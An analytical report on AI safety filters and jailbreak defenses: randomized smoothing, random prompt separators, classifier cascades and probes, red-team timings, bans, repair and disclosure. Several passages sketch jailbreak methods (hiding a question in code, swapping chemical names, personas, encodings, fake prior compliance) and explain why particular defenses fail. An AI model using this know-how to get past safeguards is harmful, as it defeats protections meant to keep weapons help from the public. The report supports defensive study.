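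Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans. Their attack triggered many flags, and they noted that an ordinary account would probably have been banned. They recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one separately. Companies can do this because every test of a hidden filter must pass through their servers, as with an antivirus maker's cloud checks.

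### When randomness helps

Randomness is more useful against people who copy an attack than against the person who invents it. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak that always gets past a fixed filter. If 1,000 people try it, all of them succeed. If a randomized filter stops that jailbreak 90% of the time, about 100 succeed on the first try. But if each of them can try 20 times without penalty, about 880 eventually succeed. The randomized filter needs bans or limits on retries to keep its advantage.

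Randomness can also hinder attackers who learn by trial and error, since they can't easily tell whether a change improved the attack or they got lucky. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this benefit but point out that randomness also makes a defense harder for honest researchers to test. A randomized defense may look strong because nobody has tested it properly.

### Random changes to requests

SmoothLLM uses randomness to defend language models. It makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each, and gets the model's response to every copy. It then follows the majority, so if most copies lead to a refusal, the user gets a refusal. It mainly targets GCG, a jailbreak that adds computer-generated gibberish to a request and tends to fail if a few characters change.

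The vote magnifies whatever the random changes do to a single copy. With 11 copies, if the changes break an attack in 70% of copies, the majority will refuse 92% of the time. If they break a sturdier attack in only 30% of copies, the majority will refuse 8% of the time, and the defender would have done better with a single copy. With many more copies, the vote almost always stops the fragile attack and almost never stops the sturdy one, so chance hardly affects the result. Lucas and colleagues similarly found that the image defense that inspired SmoothLLM got its strength from combining noisy copies, not from the noise being unpredictable.

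*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG attacks to below 1%. In the paper's adaptive test, attacks generated against SmoothLLM itself did no better than those generated against an undefended model. But that test covered only GCG, the type of attack that random characters disrupt most easily.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested SmoothLLM and five other defenses against jailbreaks written in fluent language, such as role-play. They used 100 prompts from public sources on six openly available models. SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in the prompt, made these attacks more successful than they were with no defense. A filter that looks for statistically odd text caught nothing in 3,000 trials, and a monitor that follows whole conversations missed 88% of the successful jailbreaks.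 Nobody had adapted the prompts to any defense, so an attacker could have done this well by copying prompts from the internet.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that rewords each garbled copy of the prompt into normal text before the model sees it. They report that this also works well against adaptive attacks. They also prove a guarantee for defenses of this kind. To refuse an attack at least 95% of the time, a defense needs each copy to produce a refusal with a probability of about 89% if it makes ten copies, or 62% if it makes 100.

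The proof is sound, but an attacker can look for requests whose copies are refused less often, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far that rate can fall. The guarantee for SmoothLLM in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) has a similar gap. It reasonably assumes that attackers can't see the random choices. It also assumes that changing enough characters will usually neutralize the attack, but fluent jailbreaks avoid this weakness.

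### Random separators and hidden rules

Other proposals randomize the instructions that surround a request. An AI agent's prompt often marks where untrusted text begins and ends, and an attacker who knows the markers can imitate them. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, choose a pair of markers at random for each request, from a pool of 84. They give the chance that an attack succeeds when the attacker knows the whole pool as

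P = 1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *p*

where *n* is the number of pairs and *p* is the average chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess. With 84 pairs and a *p* of 5%, the result is 6.1%. Even an unlimited pool would only bring it down to 5%, because the remaining attacks don't depend on guessing the markers. They are a form of circumvention, and adding more pairs does nothing to stop them.

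In tests with 1,200 attack texts, between 1.8% and 8.2% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The texts were fixed, and Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) tested the method against a newer attack published by other researchers. The attack succeeded 88% of the time on Llama 3.3, compared with an average of 8.2% for attacks on that model in the original tests. When Dorzhiev and Liu generated completely new markers for every request, the success rate fell to 38%. On a second model it fell only from 45% to 38%, which could easily be chance.

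The drop on Llama is too large for unpredictability to explain. By the formula, replacing 84 pairs with an unlimited supply should help by about one percentage point, and this attack text didn't rely on guessing the markers. The new markers were probably easier for the model to recognize as boundaries, because they were long and clearly labeled, and Wang and colleagues had already found that such markers work best. Fresh markers do have one clear advantage, since a leaked pair is useless for the next request. But Dorzhiev and Liu also used fixed attack texts, so their study doesn't show how well the markers would work against an attacker who adapts.

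*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed, hidden rule for inserting punctuation into requests. A search program tried thousands of such rules and kept the one that best disrupted known jailbreaks. Across 33 models and 22 types of attack, the most common harmfulness score fell from 10 out of 10 to 2, while answers to ordinary questions hardly got worse. An operator could replace a leaked rule, as with a leaked key, but would have to repeat the search to find a new one.

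The researchers distinguish attackers who don't know about the defense, those who know about it but not its rule, and those who know the rule. They tested only attackers who didn't know about the defense, and they don't claim it would withstand attackers who know the rule. The comparison most relevant to secrecy, between attackers who know the rule and those who know only that one exists, has yet to be done.

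### Practice on public filters

Attackers can avoid bans by practicing on a public filter, much as malware authors test their work on their own machines. Anyone can download a filter such as Meta's Llama Guard, see its scores and attack it as often as they like. How much this helps against a hidden filter depends on whether the same attacks work on it.

*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) suggests that attacks developed on a different kind of system can still get past filters. The researchers developed harmful requests using an open language model, then submitted them to four filters: two versions of Llama Guard and two moderation services that OpenAI runs on its own servers. On average, about 82% of the requests got through.

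Some of those requests might have passed without any practice. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a version of Llama Guard blocked only 72% of plain harmful requests. When the researchers disguised the requests in three well-known ways, it blocked between 12% and 50%. A general moderation service is also weaker than the specialized filters that guard leading models against the most dangerous requests. Experts have needed many hours to break some of those filters.

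*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives a reason to expect attacks to carry over less from one filter to another. When the researchers tailored inputs to fool one of four classifiers, the other three strongly disagreed with it, even when they belonged to the same model family. A company could therefore run a private filter beside a public one and treat disagreement between them as a sign of an attack. The study covered only four classifiers, though, and an attacker who suspected a second filter could look for inputs that fool several at once.

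That possibility limits what a company can gain by adding filters. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that combining filters helps only as far as they make different mistakes, and that an attacker will look for the mistakes they share. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. Three of the four filters they tested were built in much the same way, by training a small language model on harmless text and known attacks, so they probably missed many of the same attacks.

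The same condition applies to switching filters, a kind of moving-target defense. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers a company that has several models of about equal accuracy and switches to another when it detects an attack. Switching takes less work than retraining, but it works only if the new model classifies the attacked inputs differently. Keeping the models secret doesn't help if they all fail in the same way.

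A company can also keep improving one filter. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a defense for AI agents that starts with 24 detection skills and writes new ones as new kinds of prompt injection appear. Its developers tested it on standard benchmarks and on a new benchmark of emerging techniques. Those tests can show whether it learns to stop existing attacks, but not whether it can keep stopping an attacker who adapts to every update.

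## AI safety filters in public use: secrecy, bans and repair

The companies with the most capable AI models train them to refuse harmful requests, use separate filters to check conversations, restrict suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses that testers report. Outsiders can't inspect most of these defenses, so much of the best evidence on how well they work comes from people the companies invited to attack them.

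### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute said in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Some of these attacks had become much harder to find. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert broke the first in ten minutes and needed more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

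That ratio somewhat exaggerates the change. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. The seven-hour attack was new, and someone who obtained a copy might also have needed only minutes, at least until the company repaired the filter. But the comparison shows that the second company had blocked the published attacks.

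Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in a talk that December that one model takes about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours.

Davies attributed the gains to companies' investment in filters and training, not to smarter models. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A smarter model can even be easier to attack if it understands a code or a language that its filter doesn't.

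Secrecy can't easily explain why a company's safeguards against one kind of misuse take 30 times as long to break as its safeguards against another. Outsiders presumably know as little about how the company guards against biological misuse as about how it guards against other misuse.

### Newer tests

The institute's 2026 results on hacking requests show no clear increase in the time an attack takes. The Decoder reported that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the next model in July, says that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours.

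Hours of expert time are becoming a poorer measure of a filter's security because attackers can automate much of the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the lab's red team used an algorithm to send one system thousands of prompts until the system gave instructions for making a lethal mixture.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, measured cost in dollars instead. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. Examples include giving the model a persona, encoding the request, and inventing earlier conversation in which the model had complied. They combined these techniques at random and also had experts choose combinations. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas,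 such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All the dollar figures are the cost of searching with FAR.AI's own tools. The figure for the two stronger models is a statistical lower limit because the search found nothing.

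Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target. This explains how GPT-5.6 Sol could withstand all 1,500 combinations in the same month that OpenAI acknowledged the institute's successful attacks on it. The leaderboard measures how well a model resists new combinations of known tricks, which an attacker with little skill would probably try first.

A lack of secrecy was not the weaker models' problem. All four companies run their models on their own servers and keep the weights private, yet the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI also found that every weakness was of a known type that other companies already defended against with publicly described methods.

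### A filter with a published design

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one of those defenses in detail. The work started from an older system that had one filter for requests and another for answers. Attackers had found two ways around it. They could scatter a harmful question through a long piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, or they could have the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. The answer filter had no access to the question, so it couldn't detect what the harmless words stood for.

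These disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. A filter that forces attackers to use such disguises therefore reduces the harm even when they get past it. This protection doesn't depend on secrecy, though an attacker may find a disguise that weakens the model less.

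Cunningham and colleagues made three main changes:

- **Judging answers in context.** A single filter reads the request and the answer together as the model writes, so it can recognize a coded answer from the question that set up the code.
- **Checking in stages.** A cheap filter reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a more expensive one. A false alarm at the first stage costs some computing time but doesn't block the user.
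- **Probing the model's internal activity.** A probe calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already produced while writing, so it costs almost nothing to run. It also tends to make different mistakes from a separate filter, which makes the two more useful together.

The final system uses the probe as its first stage, sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter, and then combines the two scores. Anthropic paid red teamers to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "serious break" in the table is an attack that got detailed answers to at least six of them.

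| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Computing cost, with the old system as 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter judging answers in context | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system. The one serious break took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, which had to get the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail.

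Cost improved more clearly than security. If the final system were only as strong as the two-stage system before it, testers would have had a 48% chance of finding at most one serious break in 198,000 attempts. If it were only as strong as the oldest system, the chance would have been about 12%. The three newer systems together had eight serious breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate, which is better evidence that judging answers in context helped. This comparison is also rough, because the systems guarded different models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between them.

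The bounty results also don't reflect what every attacker can do. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic measured the refusal rate of 0.05%, or five requests in 10,000, by running the filter on a month of real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate includes correct refusals, so wrongly refused requests make up at most 0.05% of traffic.

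An attacker can learn from the published design how Anthropic trains the probe and how much each score counts in the final decision. But Anthropic keeps the filter's weights and training data private, so attackers have to test their ideas on its servers. The probe is especially hard to practice against elsewhere because it reads the internal activity of a model that outsiders can't download.

The red teaming took place before publication, so it can't show how the filter fares against people who have read the paper. Claude Fable 5's result on the leaderboard six months later is mildly reassuring, although Anthropic may have changed its filters by then.

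### What companies publish and withhold

OpenAI also publishes the outline of its defenses. According to its GPT-5.6 card, a fast filter flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model then checks whether to block the answer. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, another filter monitors internal activity and can pause an answer partway through while a second check runs. On deliberately difficult test cases, the system caught 94.8% of dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of dangerous cybersecurity conversations.

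The card summarizes a longer internal report. OpenAI withheld the rest partly because it included "information potentially useful to attackers". It shared its scenarios for new biological threats only with selected outsiders.

OpenAI showed the institute's testers the exact wording of its rules, the slower model's reasoning about each conversation, and the filters' decisions as they happened. This suggests that OpenAI thinks these are the secrets that matter most. A real attacker would have none of this information, so the institute's attack times probably understate how long an equally skilled outsider would need.

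Nobody has published an experiment that measures how much time this information saves attackers. A company could run one by giving the information to one red team, withholding it from an equally skilled team and comparing their times. Nasr and colleagues came close with MELON, where knowing the hidden test helped attackers only a little, but MELON is much simpler than the systems guarding commercial models.

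A company can also make its filter's decisions harder to detect. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reported that Anthropic blocks some cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 and sends others to a less powerful model. If a company switched models without telling the user, an attacker would find it harder to tell which requests triggered the filter, but honest users would also get worse answers without knowing why.

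The law allows secrets of this kind. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, also allowed redactions for public safety and trade secrets, but let the state's attorney general see a fuller version. In both cases, redaction hides details from independent researchers as well as attackers.

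### Bans and vetted users

When an account sets off enough warnings, OpenAI's systems, and sometimes a person, review it more closely. The company can then monitor the account more heavily, limit what the model will do for it, or ban it. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a September update on its next major model, OpenAI added that the model would refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky.

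The best evidence that bans matter comes from tests in which OpenAI had turned bans off. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several months in which UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them in response. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak set off many warnings. OpenAI expected its monitoring to flag and eventually ban a real attacker who did this.

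Bans would help mainly against the person developing the jailbreak, because someone who receives a finished one can skip the failed attempts that would have set off the warnings. A banned attacker can also open a new account or move to a competitor. Since a search costing about $58 can find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5, some attackers might never bother with the better-defended models.

Companies can interfere less with honest users by checking who they are. OpenAI lets approved security researchers and biology organizations do some work that its filters would otherwise block. Vetting matters more as filters become stricter. OpenAI said its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and it acknowledged that they also hindered harmless users. Vetting also prevents banned users from regaining the most sensitive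 capabilities with just a new email address.

### How fast companies repair filters

The clearest published repair time is for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, not for a jailbreak of a safety filter. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation built an attack that combined two software flaws with hidden instructions to the agent. It worked about half the time and could have let someone take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the center's report.

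The available dates give only an upper limit on how long filter repairs took. Four private organizations began testing GPT-5.6's safeguards on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch. It published the system card on July 9, so none of these repairs can have taken much more than five weeks, and some may have taken hours.

A company can also look for jailbreaks itself. OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on one A100 processor. The best jailbreak initially let the model complete 10% of the tasks on a hacking test with the filters on. After repairs, the model completed none of them with the same jailbreak.

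Blocking one attack does not necessarily block similar ones. OpenAI worked to block the specific GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that the institute had reported, but the institute expected more testing to find others like them. Outsiders also cannot always check a repair. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute's six-hour jailbreak, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

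Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of well-known jailbreaks to work less well because companies block them, so they rewrote the prompts but kept the underlying tricks. The rewritten prompts still worked on two of the four models. Similarly, some game cheats search for recognizable code instead of relying on fixed locations. Blocking a particular prompt makes attackers do more work, but someone who understands why it worked can write another.

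Updates can also improve one kind of protection while leaving others weak. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

OpenAI now runs regression tests, which repeat old attacks on new versions to check that earlier repairs still work. It also tests its models' own refusals on a fixed set of jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, that model resists 98.2% of the jailbreaks in the most severe biology category, while GPT-5.6 Sol resists only 10.3%, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5. The older models evidently relied heavily on their filters. Astra's refusals add a second strong layer of defense against attacks of this kind, but testing on a fixed set can't show how well they would hold up against an attacker who adapts.

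### Who should learn about a jailbreak

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that a researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak shouldn't post it online before the company can repair it, but they disagree about what happens afterward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who test AI safeguards, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies keep far too much secret. Gleave runs FAR.AI and worked on the leaderboard.

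OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a researcher who signs may be unable to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The companies also grade the reports themselves, using unpublished criteria, even though a serious jailbreak embarrasses them.

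Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, offer less, excluding jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic treats ordinary software flaws differently. When it finds one in another company's product, it sets a deadline for disclosure. If attackers are already using the flaw, it aims for seven days, with a possible extension of seven more.

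One reason to treat jailbreaks differently from software flaws is that attackers can rework a jailbreak that a company has blocked, whereas a software flaw usually disappears from a product once its users install the repair. Publishing the full prompt could therefore help attackers even after the company has blocked it. This is a good argument for withholding the prompt and the model's answers, but not for hiding how serious the jailbreak was or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division, and also want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, warn every affected company and publish average repair times.

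A dispute in June 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge a jailbreak when its details stay private. The US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of a jailbreak that Amazon had reportedly found. The jailbreak got the model to write proofs of concept, small programs that demonstrate a software flaw, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw a copy of the findings, said the prompts supported defensive work, but the public could not check this for itself.

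Anthropic had never promised to stop every jailbreak. It said that no company could yet do so, and that it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. After the dispute, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale. Quartz (2026) reported that the scale would consider how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it works, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easy it is to discover.

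Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and its program for weapons-related jailbreaks remains confidential. If the channel doesn't lead to many copied attacks, that will weaken the case for keeping jailbreaks secret after they are fixed, at least in cybersecurity.

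### What a repair cannot undo

An AI company has a large advantage over a game company because it sees every attempt to get past its filters. It can link those attempts to an account and learn from the ones that fail.

An AI company also has a disadvantage compared with a game company. Blocking a cheat makes the next match fair again, but after a jailbreak is blocked, anyone who has already obtained dangerous instructions can still keep them and pass them on. A one-day repair is therefore excellent for a game but may come too late to stop instructions for making a weapon from spreading.

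How much this matters depends on how many answers the attacker needs. OpenAI argues that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with troubleshooting, and that a serious cyberattack would take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attack takes 50 exchanges, each has an independent 90% chance of getting past the filter, and one failure ends the attempt, the attacker would finish only about 0.5% of the time. A universal jailbreak undermines this protection because the same trick keeps working across exchanges, which is why OpenAI concentrates on finding them. But a repair can stop an attack already under way if the attacker still needs the model's help.

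Delay also has some value if defenders use the time. The UK AI Security Institute calls the gap between recognizing a dangerous capability and attackers getting practical use of it an "adaptation buffer". In that time, software companies can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws, which makes a jailbreak that helps find those flaws less useful. IT Brief New Zealand reported an example from Anthropic in which help finding a certain software flaw would once have helped an attacker greatly but now gives no advantage, because ordinary scanners can find the flaw.

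The buffer may be short. In late 2025, the institute estimated that the best models with publicly released weights were four to eight months behind the best private models. Once someone releases the weights of a model with the same dangerous ability, attackers no longer need to get past a company's filter.

Developers who release a model's weights also can't observe attackers, who can run the model on their own computers, practice there and switch off any separate filter. Attackers can cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't ban them or repair their copies. The summary of Davies's talk describes models with released weights as 15 times easier to break than private ones.

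A developer who plans to release a model's weights therefore needs protection that works without secrecy, monitoring or repair. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The institute saw early evidence that this can prevent some harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but it was still unclear how precisely developers could separate the two.
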